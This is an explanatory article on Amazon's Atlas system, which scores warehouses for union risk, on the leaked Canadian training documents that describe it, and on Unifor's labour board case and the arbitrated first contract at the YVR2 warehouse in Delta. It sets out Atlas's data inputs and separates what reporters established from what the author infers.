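# Amazon's Atlas system and the scoring of warehouses for union risk

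## What is Amazon accused of?

Atlas is an internal Amazon system that scores the company's warehouses in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom for the risk that workers will form a union, strike or take other collective action. It became public in 2026 when Amazon's own documents surfaced in a British Columbia labour case between the company and Unifor, a Canadian private-sector union. Unions and several journalists accuse Amazon of using Atlas and its artificial intelligence to spy on workers and stop unions before they form. Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) quotes the GMB, a British union with members in Amazon's warehouses, calling such tools "Orwellian".

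Amazon denies the accusation. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026), the article in the British outlet openDemocracy that made Atlas widely known, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Atlas deals with "site/building level activity only" and helps the company see where workers need more support.

The evidence is a set of training documents for Amazon managers in Canada, with spreadsheets that rank warehouses by risk and an appendix that explains Atlas. The figures date from 2024. Amazon wrote this material for its own staff, so it carries more weight than a union's account of the same practices would. The documents bluntly call Atlas a "labour risk framework" for evaluating, among other things, "labour union targets". They explain what the system is for and how managers should read it, but they cannot show whether the scores proved right, what a particular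 manager did after seeing one, or whether Amazon still runs Atlas in the same form. The documents look genuine. Sagan's *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (2026) reports that when Unifor tried to use them before the province's labour board, Amazon objected that they were "legally irrelevant". The company's reply to openDemocracy also explains the purpose of Atlas without denying that the system exists.

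The documents support some parts of the accusation better than others. Amazon's own text makes plain that it scores warehouses for union risk. Whether this is spying depends on how one regards the inputs. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) lists comments on the company's internal message board, answers to daily survey questions and posts on Reddit among Atlas's inputs, but the labour score is one number for a whole building. The system's purpose is also disputed. Amazon's leaders are told in the documents that higher scores, which mean lower risk, are "better". Michael Newman, a partner at the London law firm Leigh Day, told openDemocracy that this makes it clear "they think the union is bad", while Amazon says that it wants to address the issues workers raise. Both could be true, since dealing with complaints early is also a way to keep a union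 out.

The "AI" in the headlines is text analysis and statistical prediction, which large companies were using long before the current generation of chatbots. Rosenblum describes software that picks out phrases and common keywords in workers' comments. *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* (Fong, 2026) describes a "mathematical forecasting model" behind the score.

### Warehouses and site codes

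Amazon's main warehouses are fulfilment centres, where workers receive goods, store them, and pick and pack customers' orders. Sortation centres group the parcels by destination, delivery stations load them into vans, and air hubs move them between regions. Amazon calls its warehouse workers "associates". One of them, Garfield Hylton, a 62-year-old GMB member near Coventry, receives goods and dispatches them to other warehouses. Hylton told openDemocracy that Amazon logs every product workers scan and every pause between scans, and uses the results to set productivity targets. This minute-by-minute tracking of individuals, which workers already knew about, is separate from Atlas, although press accounts often mention the two together.

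Each building has a site code, usually a nearby airport's code and a number. YVR2 is the fulfilment centre in Delta, outside Vancouver, where Unifor represents the workers. JFK8 is on Staten Island in New York. BHX4 is Hylton's warehouse, and EMA4 is a robotic fulfilment centre in Sutton Coldfield, on the edge of Birmingham. The two British sites were among 16 that Amazon's documents placed in Tier 1, the highest of five risk classes.

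Scoring by building matters legally as well as practically, because unions at Amazon have fought for and won their rights one site at a time. JFK8 has a certified union, but LDJ5, a sortation centre across the street, does not, and the documents rank LDJ5 separately as a Tier 1 site. Atlas therefore scores the unit in which a union drive succeeds or fails. Amazon's answer that Atlas works only at site level addresses the complaint about watching individuals, but it does much less to address the complaint that the company is trying to head off unions.

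### How workers gain a union

In North America, an organising drive usually starts with workers signing union membership cards. The goal is certification, the legal step that makes the union the workers' bargaining representative. The employer must then negotiate, but a first contract may still be years away.

In Canada, the provinces set the labour rules for most private employers, including what managers may say to workers during a union drive. In British Columbia, a union submits its signed cards to the Labour Relations Board (BCLRB). If enough of the workforce has signed, the board can certify the union without a vote; with somewhat less support, a vote decides. Because these thresholds are shares of the workforce, an employer can make them harder to reach by adding employees. *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) recounts the board's finding that Amazon responded to Unifor's 2024 application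 by trying to increase the number of employees at YVR2, which diluted the union's support. In July 2025 the board let the Delta workers unionise without a vote, after upholding Unifor's complaint that Amazon had subverted its earlier attempts to organise them.

In the United States the cards normally lead to an election run by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), in which the union needs a majority of the votes cast. Workers at BHM1 in Bessemer, Alabama, have voted twice without winning a union. Workers at JFK8 voted for one in 2022 and it was certified, but Fong writes that Amazon has refused to bargain there, even after the NLRB ordered the company to do so in April 2026.

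In British Columbia, that kind of deadlock can go to first-contract arbitration, in which a neutral third party sets the terms of a first collective agreement. The BCLRB ordered it for YVR2 in August 2026. By late November the Delta workers had a contract, and according to Unifor's *Amazon workers head into peak season with a union contract* (2026), they are the only Amazon warehouse workers in North America with one.

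The British system separates union membership from recognition, which North American practice tends to combine. A worker in the UK can join a union whether or not the employer deals with it, as Hylton has. Recognition gives the union the right to bargain for the whole group of workers. If an employer refuses to grant it voluntarily, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot. The committee ruled that the GMB could hold one at Coventry, Personnel Today reported. Workers there had already staged the first UK strike against Amazon in January 2023. About 2,600 people took part in the July 2024 ballot, and the GMB lost by 28 votes. That is the closest it has come to recognition at any Amazon site in the UK, so the warehouse's place in Tier 1 is unsurprising.

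In both US and Canadian law, an unfair labour practice is conduct by an employer or a union that interferes with these rights in ways the law forbids. Unifor, for example, complained that Amazon had denied the Delta workers an annual raise that it gave to employees elsewhere in the province. The BCLRB sided with Unifor on the wage issue in February 2026, and Amazon then raised the workers' pay.

Amazon's own training tells managers not to threaten, interrogate, promise or spy, which is a serviceable summary of what an employer may not do. As an example of spying, Press reports, the training describes a manager who overhears workers planning a union meeting at the local Applebee's and suddenly decides to eat there for the first time. Atlas is very different from a manager listening in at a restaurant, and much of the legal argument concerns whether the ban on spying can cover it. *Who's Got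 the Power?* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, urges the NLRB to find that managing workers by algorithm is an unfair labour practice in itself, which implies that the board does not treat it as one now.

British law relies more on specific prohibitions. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, for instance, bars employers from making a worker an offer whose sole or main purpose is to keep them out of an independent union. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *‘Out of control’ Amazon UK accused of deploying QR codes* cites this provision in its account of an earlier GMB claim against Amazon at Coventry.

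### The order of the reports

openDemocracy brought the story to a wide audience, but it came late to it. The first report appeared four and a half months earlier, on 1 June 2026, in The Logic, a Canadian business and technology publication. Sagan described there how Amazon tracked signs of union activity across its sites, sorted the sites into tiers and trained managers to respond. Delta was in Tier 1. The article did not name Atlas, and its news was as much the legal setback for Unifor, because the BCLRB had just barred the union from using the documents in its cases.

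The documents drew fresh attention on 14 September, when Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, published Fong's article with a link to the file, which Unifor had supplied. The article compared the material with Amazon's record in New York and Quebec. Two days later, the labour journalist Alex Press used the spreadsheets in a newsletter to show which warehouses worried Amazon and what their workers were complaining about, from safety in Pontiac, Michigan, to the music playlists in Woodland Park, New Jersey. Press noted that the data came from 2024.

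On 30 September the American news site Truthout published Rosenblum's article, which made Atlas its main subject and gave the fullest list of its inputs. Fong had already used the name Atlas in the version of the Jacobin article that the Canadian site Socialist Project reprinted on 23 September, although some later accounts say the name first came out in Rosenblum's article. Rosenblum added the argument that Atlas forecasts organising as well as measuring it, and compared it to the "precrime" police of the film *Minority Report*. Amazon did not answer Truthout's request for comment.

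The story then reached Britain. On 8 October Collins (2026), in *Amazon accused of using 'Orwellian' AI-powered union surveillance system*, reported the GMB's protest for TechRadar, a large consumer-technology site. Breese's report in openDemocracy on 16 October covered the two British warehouses in Tier 1 and included interviews with Hylton and a GMB organiser, a lawyer's reading of the documents and, most usefully, Amazon's reply about Atlas. Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, summarised that report on 19 October and added the GMB's demand that the public should know if Amazon uses such systems in the UK. de Boer, in *Amazon’s Secret 'Atlas' AI*, an undated piece on the site Gadget Review, covers the same material.

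Several of these writers and outlets openly take labour's side. Truthout describes itself as a resource for "activists, movement leaders and workers". Fong and Rosenblum are colleagues at the Center for Work and Democracy. Fong argued in Jacobin in March that the labour movement must "go all in" on organising Amazon, and Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Is Using AI to Disempower Workers*, called on American unions to fight back. Press suggested that the Teamsters union, which leads much of the organising at Amazon in the United States, might benefit from reading the company's own research. Unifor, which gave the file to both Fong and Truthout, is a party to the dispute.

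These loyalties affect how the sources describe Atlas more than the facts they report. The Logic has no such commitment, and its account of the tiers and the tracking agrees with the later ones. The campaigning shows in how widely some sources say Atlas is used. Rosenblum says it measures unrest at worksites "around the world", and TechRadar's headline uses the same phrase, but the warehouses in openDemocracy's account are in three countries.

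Agreement among the later articles is also weaker confirmation than their number suggests, because Fong, Rosenblum, Breese and Novara Media all link to the same file, and Press worked from the same cache. By early December 2026, searches had found no coverage of Atlas by large news organisations, including the Guardian, the BBC, Reuters and Bloomberg. None of the published accounts quotes anyone who built Atlas or used its scores to run a warehouse.

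## How did the documents become public, and how did the case end?

Amazon had to hand over the documents during legal proceedings over the YVR2 warehouse. In May 2026 the British Columbia Labour Relations Board (BCLRB) refused to let Unifor use them as evidence, and the union later gave them to reporters. Unifor still got its contract on the basis of other evidence. An arbitrator imposed the terms on 13 November 2026, and Amazon is still trying to overturn them.

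### Certification without a count

Sagan (2025) reports in *Amazon goes to court to fight landmark B.C. union ruling* that Unifor began organising in Delta in June 2023. By the spring of 2024 it believed that most of the workers had signed cards, and it applied for certification. Phan Nay (2026) writes in *Inside the Amazon Decertification Campaign* that a union needs cards from 55 per cent of the workforce to be certified without a vote and 45 per cent to get a vote. The Delta application went to a vote, but the ballots stayed sealed while the two sides argued over other legal challenges. The board certified the union without counting the ballots, so it is slightly misleading to say that the workers unionised without a vote.

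In May 2024 Unifor complained that Amazon was trying to defeat the union drive by hiring people it did not need. In *How Three Simple Labor Laws Helped Unions Organize Amazon, UBER*, Doorey (2025) points to some of the most damaging evidence, messages in which Amazon managers discussed how to justify 50 to 100 immediate hires. For every 100 hires, the union would have had to collect another 55 cards.

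The board also objected to the way Amazon campaigned. The company sent in a "Field Team" of senior managers from across North America and campaigned against the union through posters, videos, phone calls, emails and individual conversations with workers. Employers in Canada may give their opinion of unions, but the board held that Amazon had gone well beyond this by overwhelming workers with messages, and that some of the messages implied workers could lose existing benefits. Amazon later argued that the volume of its messages, rather than their content, had put it in breach. That argument omits the implied threats and the improper inducements that the board found.

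Vice-chair Gurleen Sahota ruled for the union in July 2025, and the board certified Unifor as a remedy for Amazon's conduct, a step known as remedial certification. Sahota reasoned that, after the surplus hiring and the campaign, it would be difficult to find out what the employees really wanted, and that no lesser remedy would deter Amazon enough. Such orders are rare, and Doorey counts this as the board's fourteenth since 2014. The board also told Amazon to stop breaching the labour code and to let Unifor meet the workers on paid time.

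Because the certification was remedial, nobody knows whether Unifor had majority support in 2024. Amazon has made this its main public argument. Its spokesperson Eileen Hards complained to The Tyee, a news site in British Columbia, that the board had certified the union "without counting a single vote". That is accurate, but the board had found that Amazon had distorted the workforce whose wishes a count would measure.

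Amazon asked the board to reconsider, and a second panel refused on 5 August 2025. The panel saw "a deliberate decision by the employer" to enlarge the workforce and considered this more serious than an ordinary unfair labour practice. It regarded padding the list of employees as the employer's equivalent of a union submitting fraudulent membership cards, and as an attempt to defeat the labour code.

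On 5 September Amazon asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia for a judicial review of whether the board's decision was lawful, and for the board's orders to be suspended in the meantime. Its lawyers argued that bargaining before the review would do "irreparable harm" by straining relations with employees and costing the company money for a union that might later be dissolved. Colin Gusikoski, a lawyer for Unifor, replied that such reviews rarely succeed. Bargaining went ahead while the challenge was pending.

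### The withheld pay rise

In 2025 Amazon raised pay at its other sites in the Vancouver area but left out YVR2. The company said the law froze employment terms at the warehouse, as it generally does after a union is certified. Unifor viewed the exclusion as a penalty for joining a union.

On 13 February 2026, vice-chair Jonathan Hanvelt ruled for Unifor in *Amazon Canada Fulfillment Services, ULC -and- Unifor, Local 114* (Hanvelt, 2026). He ordered Amazon to give the Delta workers the same increases as workers at the other sites, backdated to the day those sites received them. Amazon had an established practice of reviewing pay every year and applying the result across its sites. Hanvelt reasoned that the freeze preserved this practice, so Amazon had changed the workers' conditions by skipping the annual review at YVR2. Unifor expected the decision to bring the workers more than C$1 million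 in back pay.

Hanvelt postponed the union's remaining allegations. Amazon has since stressed that the ruling contained no finding of anti-union animus, meaning that hostility to the union motivated its actions, and has called the matter a reasonable disagreement over how to read the law. Unifor had hoped the internal documents would prove that motive.

### Why the board kept the documents out

After the certification, Unifor filed further complaints about the pay rise, witness intimidation, discipline of union supporters, anti-union messages on Amazon's internal systems and failure to follow the board's orders. Amazon denied them. Sagan reports that in the hearings, the union asked the board to consider four internal documents that Amazon used partly to train managers, and to let it question an Amazon witness about them. Unifor argued that the documents would help the board judge whether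 Amazon had acted out of hostility to the union. Amazon objected that they were irrelevant, since none of the complaints was about training.

The board agreed with Amazon in May 2026 because Unifor's original complaints had not raised the issue of training. Justin Gniposky, the union's director of organising, called the ruling "concerning" and said Unifor might ask for reconsideration.

On this account, the board decided only that the evidence did not fit the complaints before it. It did not find the documents false or the practices in them lawful, and it made no finding against Amazon based on them.

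Rosenblum writes that the proceedings obliged Amazon to turn the documents over to the board and to Unifor. The board, which is a labour tribunal rather than a court, then declined to consider them, so "court documents" is a loose description. No court or tribunal is known to have relied on them or made any finding about Atlas.

The arbitration order of August 2026 mentions neither Atlas nor the training material. Readers of Rosenblum's article could easily conclude that the documents helped Unifor win, because it describes the union's certification, the order and the release of the documents in quick succession. The board's findings against Amazon concern its hiring, its campaign inside the warehouse and its pay decision, and the board reached them after hearing both sides. They are stronger evidence of how Amazon treated this union than anything in the leaked file, but they don't show how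 Amazon scores its warehouses.

### How the talks broke down

Unifor and Rosenblum say bargaining began in December 2025, while Amazon says it began on 30 October. Unifor (2025) announced on 23 October that it had filed the papers to begin negotiations, and the mediator who later joined the talks counted about 11 days of meetings from October to February. King (2026), in *Amazon Workers In B.C. Have Made Labour History*, counts ten sessions between December and February. The two counts would be consistent if the two sides met once in October and began regular sessions in December. Amazon's chronology is consistent with this, as it says the company presented its first comprehensive proposal on the second day of bargaining, and that proposal is dated 3 December. October is the better answer, although little of substance seems to have happened before December.

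The mediator, Mark Brown, joined in March 2026 and gave up on a negotiated deal in May. Brown (2026), in *In the Matter of a Section 55 (6) Report*, identified Amazon's position on productivity as a central obstacle. The company wanted Unifor to accept in the contract that its current expectations for productivity, quality and inactive time were reasonable. It also wanted the right to change them later in line with its non-union fulfilment centres in the province. Unifor would be told about material changes but could not challenge them as unreasonable. Amazon said it would "never" move from this position.

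Brown contrasted this with Amazon's position on pay. Unifor had proposed a rise of 4 per cent in the first year and 3.5 per cent in each of the next two, or whatever Amazon gave its other local sites if that was more. Amazon said "never" to that too. It replied, fairly, that the union wanted the better of two figures, not just parity with other warehouses. It also pointed out that Unifor had accepted an attendance clause with the same structure as the productivity clause, though only on condition that Amazon accept the union's proposal on work standards.

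Brown was more critical of the timing. Amazon made no wage offer until 16 April 2026, after Brown had urged it more than once to make one. The offer was 2.5 per cent and then 2 per cent, in a shorter contract. Without a wage figure, the union could not work out what the rest of the package was worth. Brown concluded that Amazon had failed to make a reasonable effort to reach an agreement, and recommended on 1 June that a third party with the power to impose terms settle the contract. The Logic happened to publish its story about the documents the same day.

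### Why the board ordered arbitration

Unifor accepted the recommendation and Amazon rejected it, so the decision went to Andres Barker, an associate chair of the board. The board's long-standing policy is that employers and unions should negotiate their own first contracts, and should normally resort to a strike or a lockout if they cannot agree. In a lockout, the employer keeps employees from working until the dispute is settled. The board imposes a contract mainly where one side's conduct has caused the talks to fail.

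In *Amazon Canada Fulfillment Services, ULC*, Barker (2026) ordered arbitration on 4 August. This is the first written decision to apply a 2019 amendment that allows the board to consider how both sides behaved before and after it certified a union as a remedy. Barker argued that Amazon's earlier breaches were still affecting bargaining. Unifor was negotiating for a workforce whose make-up Amazon had manipulated and whose support for the union had never been tested in the usual way. Those workers had also lost their pay review after the certification. A union in that position is less able to bargain or to make a credible threat to strike.

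Amazon objected that these events were up to three years old and that the extra hires, who still worked at YVR2, had not stopped the union from negotiating. Barker accepted that time had passed but gave the consequences more weight. Barker also warned that remedial certification should not lead automatically to arbitration, since that would punish an employer twice for the same conduct. As a second ground, Barker found the dispute so bitter and drawn-out that the two sides were unlikely to settle it themselves, and that a strike or lockout would probably make it worse. Barker therefore saw no need to rule on the union's claim that Amazon had bargained in bad faith.

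Amazon had also argued that arbitration would take away its employees' right to strike, which Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects. It added that a lockout is a form of expression, which the Charter protects for employers. Doorey, in *The Odyssey*, finds it absurd for one of the world's most anti-union companies to champion the right to strike. Barker answered that the union speaks for the workers collectively and had itself asked for arbitration. Barker also held that even if a lockout counts as expression, the order was a proportionate response to what Amazon had done.

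### The imposed contract

James Dorsey, a veteran arbitrator in the province, issued the contract on 13 November 2026. Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026) gives the number of workers as 800, while Amazon says more than 700. Regular warehouse workers start at C$24.15 an hour, and hourly rates reach C$29 by the end of the agreement. Workers with ten years' service get an extra week of vacation, and severance pay can reach 18 weeks. The contract also gives workers a formal way to challenge management decisions. It lasts about three years. Unifor gives the end date as 13 November 2029, while King, who had copies of the award and the contract, gives 31 October.

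King, whose column is sympathetic to the union, calls it an important first contract but says it does not completely transform the workplace, since several provisions keep existing conditions in place. Amazon goes further, saying the terms on wages, scheduling, layoffs and benefits are largely what workers already had. ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026) also reports that Amazon objects to the dues. Every employee in the unit must join the union and pay up to C$1,064 in the first year, which Amazon says could leave some with less take-home pay than before.

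Amazon also objects that the workers never voted on the contract. This objection has some force, because Doorey's 2025 defense of remedial certification rested partly on the fact that Canadian workers must still ratify any collective agreement by majority vote. Arbitration removed that safeguard in Delta. The union answers that Amazon's breaches of the law made arbitration necessary, and the board's reasoning supports that answer.

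The company has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to overturn the arbitration order. It also wants the court to halt the contract until the board has dealt with some employees' attempt to remove the union. As of late November 2026, the contract was in force and no ruling on these requests had been reported.

### The attempt to remove the union

The attempt to remove the union, known as decertification, may affect the contract more than the court case does. Workers voted on it in July 2026, after the union had been certified for a year, but the ballots are sealed while the board considers whether the decertification application can go ahead. Doorey explains that if it does and the workers have voted against Unifor, the union loses its certification and the contract becomes void. If the board decides that Amazon's conduct tainted the application and dismisses it, the contract stands,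 subject to the court challenge. King reported on 24 November that the question was still open.

Unifor and the account promoting the campaign disagree about who is behind it. In June, an Instagram account began urging workers to leave the union, and described itself as independent of management. Priyanka Sharma, one of the employees who run it, told Phan Nay that about 10 to 15 people support the account. As a process assistant, Sharma assigns other workers their duties and checks that they meet targets, but belongs to the bargaining unit. In a complaint dated 7 August, Unifor alleged that managers had created the account or helped create it, that they had approached employees at work about signing the forms, and that a company website called "YVR2 Facts" encouraged decertification. Amazon did not respond to The Tyee's questions, and the board had not yet tested the allegations.

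Four of Unifor's unfair labour practice complaints were still pending before the B.C. Labour Relations Board in August. The board's *Decisions* list shows at least one further ruling between Amazon and Unifor since the arbitration order, along with a request to reconsider it, but the list gives only the parties' names, not the subject. Unifor has also begun organising at Amazon warehouses around Toronto.

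### What the file can prove

The training material for Canadian managers is more than 100 pages long, and some of its guidance varies by province. The appendix on Atlas begins on page 19 of the file that reporters have shared, presumably because that file combines several documents. The material was intended for people who would use the scores, so it was unlikely to include a full technical account of the model.

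Because the file came from Canada, it also provides limited evidence about other countries. Its spreadsheets show that Amazon scored warehouses in the United States and Britain, but not that managers in Coventry or Staten Island saw the scores or received the same training as managers in Delta.

The figures date from 2024, so the ranking shows what worried Amazon then. Amazon closed all seven of its Quebec warehouses in 2025, for reasons it says were unrelated to the union there, and the union drive at Delta, undecided in 2024, has since led to a contract. Amazon may also have changed the inputs, the scoring or the list of countries, but the file doesn't show whether it has. Amazon defended the purpose of Atlas in its reply to openDemocracy in October 2026, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the system is still in use.

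Also in 2024, Unifor applied to represent the Delta workers. There is no public evidence that a labour score from Atlas prompted the surplus hiring or the arrival of the field team. Amazon knew about the drive by then, and would not have needed a statistical model to see that a union which had applied for certification was a serious prospect.

The best reason to think the documents are authentic is that Amazon itself disclosed them. Amazon also objected that they were irrelevant, and if it had thought them forged or altered, it could have made that much simpler objection instead. When Sagan asked about particular passages, Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser did not address them, but said that the company had followed the law and that talking openly about unions was "perfectly legal". Amazon did not dispute the contents in any of its reported statements.

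A more realistic concern is that the file gives a selective picture, since reporters got it from Unifor, which had obtained it for use against Amazon. Other company material might show how often managers consulted the scores, or whether they used them to fix the problems workers raised, but Amazon has not published any.

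## What information does Atlas take in?

Atlas draws on what a warehouse's workers write, Amazon's records about the workplace, conditions in the surrounding area, and organising activity that managers have noticed. Amazon puts the total at "hundreds of data points", of which Rosenblum names about fifteen. The phrase may mean hundreds of separate measures, or a smaller number repeated every week or month.

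Amazon would have much of this information anyway, since any large employer records injuries and departures. Hylton, the Coventry worker, objects to the amount. He told Breese it creates a huge imbalance of power, because workers have only their own experience to defend themselves with.

### What workers write

Workers use the Voice of the Associate (VOA) board to raise concerns with senior leaders, so they expect management to read their posts. They have less reason to expect that Amazon will also use those posts to estimate union risk. Hylton did not know Amazon did this until the GMB told him about Atlas.

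Amazon also asks its staff a question every day through a survey tool called Connections. According to Fong, the question goes to any employee at a computer or workstation device. In one example, which Breese reproduces from a US employee's screen, Amazon asks how far the employee agrees with the statement "I am optimistic about the future of AI at Amazon." Employees answer questions like this on a scale, so Amazon can average the answers for a warehouse and track the average over time.

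The answers may not be very candid. In a Fortune article, *Amazon often says its employees are satisfied*, Del Rey (2024) reported that many employees doubted the survey's anonymity. Amazon's spokesperson Margaret Callahan replied that answers are confidential, that answering is optional, and that managers see combined results only for teams of at least four people. Employees countered that a manager can often guess who answered what even in a somewhat larger team. Some said that managers coached them on their answers, which Callahan said was against company policy. Others gave favorable answers to protect a manager they liked.

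All of this would make a warehouse's workers look more contented than they are. The distortion is probably worst in warehouses where workers most fear their managers, and some of those are likely places for a union drive. Atlas may correct for it, but no published account describes a correction.

According to the documents, Amazon also follows Reddit and other outside forums to gauge the mood of what people are saying about each site. Reddit users generally post under pseudonyms, and people who have left Amazon or never worked there can join in. To count a thread towards one warehouse, Amazon must somehow match it to that site, perhaps by looking for site codes in the text, but reporters have not found out how.

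Fong lists several more ways managers hear from workers, including all-hands meetings, short briefings before a shift, walks around the site and birthday parties. These appear in Amazon's training on employee relations, but not in any published list of Atlas's inputs.

### Workplace records and local conditions

The workplace records on Rosenblum's list cover the training that employees have completed, health and safety incidents from first aid to serious injuries, workers' feedback on management, how long people have worked at the site, how many leave, and the temperature indoors. Temperature was among the leading complaints at LDJ5, the Staten Island sortation centre. Amazon probably includes it because a run of hot days indoors could help the company anticipate such complaints before anyone posts them.

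Turnover is harder to interpret. High turnover may well be a sign of unhappy workers, but it also hampers a union, because workers who have signed cards quit and organisers have to start again with their replacements. No weights have come to light, so nobody outside Amazon knows whether turnover raises or lowers a site's labour score, or how any other input affects it.

The local conditions are the minimum wage, other features of the area's economy, the outdoor temperature, and whether the warehouse is close to another workplace with union activity. None of these depends on what the warehouse's own workers say or do. If these conditions count towards the score, as the documents suggest, a warehouse could be rated riskier because of an organising drive at a nearby workplace. LDJ5, which is across the street from the unionised JFK8, is a likely example.

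Inputs like these fit Amazon's description of Atlas as a building-level system, but fit less well with its explanation that Atlas shows where associates need more support. A company can learn little from a union drive at a neighbouring workplace about whether its own workers are too hot or badly managed, but it can use that information to predict where organisers may turn next.

### The events that managers record

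When managers detect organising activity, Amazon records it as an "employee relations event" and gives it a severity score. According to Rosenblum, "high severity" events include workers signing union cards, groups of workers taking demands to management, protests, sickouts (in which many employees call in sick together) and work stoppages. The published accounts do not describe the lower scores or identify who does the scoring. Breese says Atlas also takes account of previous industrial action, so the Coventry strikes would presumably count.

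Card signing gets the same top grade as stoppages and sickouts, which reduce Amazon's output on the day, even though signing a card disrupts nothing and can happen away from work. The rating therefore can't measure disruption alone. It seems to reflect how close a warehouse is to having a union, and the grade for card signing is some of the best evidence in the documents for the unions' reading of what Atlas is for.

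These records depend on what managers notice and write down. Amazon tells managers not to interrogate workers or spy on them, so they should learn about card signing only from what happens in the open or what workers volunteer. A watchful manager will record more events than an inattentive one, and a well-hidden union drive may leave no record. Some differences between warehouses in the data will therefore reflect differences between their managers.

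### How software handles the text

According to Rosenblum, Atlas searches workers' comments for common keywords and phrases, and also looks at how many upvotes and other responses each comment gets and whether they are positive, negative or neutral. A complaint that forty colleagues endorse presumably matters more than one that everybody ignores. Amazon tells managers that this helps them "look around corners to identify developing themes" and "tailor strategic responses" to emerging risk.

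Sagan reports that Amazon also treated a spike in negative chatter on its feedback platform and on Reddit as a possible sign that a union drive was coming. To notice a spike, the company needs to know how much workers at a site normally complain.

An upvote on a complaint about broken fans usually signals agreement with a criticism of the warehouse. If the software simply counted it as a positive reaction, a popular complaint would register as satisfaction with the warehouse. Amazon has presumably dealt with such an obvious problem, but the published accounts do not explain how.

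In the results for LDJ5, the spreadsheet listed the leading concerns as "bathroom breaks, equipment, rest breaks, leadership/management, temperature". It also recorded that "internal activists" were organising, which must have come from a source other than a keyword count, most likely managers' reports.

### Which parts are AI?

Amazon does not use the term "AI" in the passages that reporters have quoted from the appendix on Atlas. The closest reference is in a separate set of training slides. According to Fong's paraphrase of them, Amazon compiles the answers to its daily questions, analyses them with machine learning models and summarises them for managers. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This is reasonable evidence that Amazon applied AI to the survey answers, although the slides describe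 its feedback channels in general and not Atlas in particular.

For the VOA posts and Reddit threads, the "AI" label comes from the press. Rosenblum writes that Atlas "uses AI" to identify phrases, but at that point quotes only the words "common keywords" from Amazon. A simple program can find common keywords by counting how often each word appears and comparing that with its usual frequency. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could also match complaints that mean the same thing but share no keyword, such as "no time to sit down" and "my fifteen minutes is really eight". Such models were widely available by 2024, the date of the figures in the documents, so Amazon could have used either method.

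Journalists also use different terms for the step that turns these inputs into a score. Breese calls Atlas an "AI forecasting tool", while Fong describes the model only as mathematical. Both descriptions could fit the same model, and the published accounts do not identify its type.

A summary line in Collins's article makes the strongest claim, that Amazon used "an AI algorithm to collect data from workers", but there is little support for this. Workers type the posts, managers report the events, and an ordinary program can copy posts from a website. Sagan, who broke the story, did not mention AI.

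Amazon's recruitment suggests that it wants more of this kind of analysis. In *Data Scientist Employee Relations* (2025), a job advertisement for a post in Seattle, Amazon asks for someone to build "sophisticated analytic models" and find ways to measure the experience of the workforce "at multiple levels in the organization". In another advertisement, *Principal, Employee Relations*, it seeks a researcher to detect "employee sentiment patterns" and develop "predictive risk models to anticipate ER [employee relations] challenges before they escalate". A system like Atlas would need this work, but nothing shows that the people Amazon hired worked on Atlas.

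The type of software probably matters less to workers than the headlines suggest. Amazon could learn from a simple word count that complaints about breaks were rising at one warehouse. A language model would miss fewer complaints and could summarise thousands of posts cheaply, giving managers a fuller picture of what people were saying.

### Are names attached to the data?

Amazon told Breese that it does "not track individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership", or any personal data. The labour score is consistent with that because it describes a building, but the posts and survey answers behind it come from individuals. Amazon has not explained whether it removes their names before combining the material, or whether Atlas ever receives the names.

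There is some evidence that Amazon can connect a VOA post with its author. SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, reported in 2022 that a US labour board official had found merit in a union claim about one employee's use of the VOA board at the Staten Island warehouse. This predates the Atlas documents and concerns a single worker, but it suggests that posting there was not anonymous. Callahan described the survey as "confidential". Unlike an anonymous answer, a confidential one can still have a name attached that the company keeps from managers.

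According to the documents, the analysis of comments is supposed to allow a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion". "Population" could mean everyone at the site, but it more naturally means part of the workforce, such as the night shift or one department. To pick out such a group, Amazon would have to keep some information about who wrote each comment, even if it dropped the name. In a small department, that information could be enough to identify someone. Whether it legally counts as personal data varies by country.

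It is also unclear how long Amazon keeps the material. The spreadsheets compare one month with the next, so the company must keep earlier results for each site, but it could either delete the original posts or store them for years.

### From one complaint to a theme

Reporters have described only part of the process, so a reader has to fill in the rest. Suppose a worker at a fulfilment centre is annoyed that the break room is far away.

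| Stage | Basis |
|---|---|
| The worker writes on the VOA board that the walk to the break room uses up a third of every break. | The post is invented. Rosenblum lists the VOA board as an input. |
| Nine colleagues upvote the post. | The upvotes are invented. Rosenblum's account includes upvotes and their number. |
| Software copies the post into Atlas and labels it with the site code. | Inferred. Atlas gives results by site, so it needs to know the site. It may also copy the worker's name, shift or department. |
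| The software picks out "break room" as a common phrase. | Rosenblum describes this kind of step. The choice of phrase is inferred. |
| The software treats the nine upvotes as support for a complaint. | Inferred. Rosenblum reports that Atlas considers whether reactions are positive, negative or neutral, but not how it classes an upvote on a complaint. |
| The software, or an analyst, puts the post with similar ones under "rest breaks". | Inferred. The spreadsheet has such a theme, but the accounts of it do not explain how Amazon forms themes. |
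| "Rest breaks" appears in the spreadsheet among the site's leading concerns. | Rosenblum reports this for LDJ5. Here it is inferred, and it assumes that many other workers made the same complaint. |
| The complaints lower the site's labour score. | Inferred. Comments feed into the score, but their weight is unknown. |

The grouping stage must involve more than a search for one word. At LDJ5, Amazon listed rest breaks and bathroom breaks as separate concerns, and a search for "break" would have mixed them with each other and with complaints about equipment that breaks. Either the software could use context or someone corrected its results.

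A manager who saw "rest breaks" in the spreadsheet could move the break room or lengthen the break, which is roughly how Amazon says it uses Atlas. The manager could also use the "deep dive" to find out which group of workers was complaining. It is unclear from the published accounts whether that search would identify only a department or the individual worker who wrote the post.

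## How does Atlas turn the information into a score?

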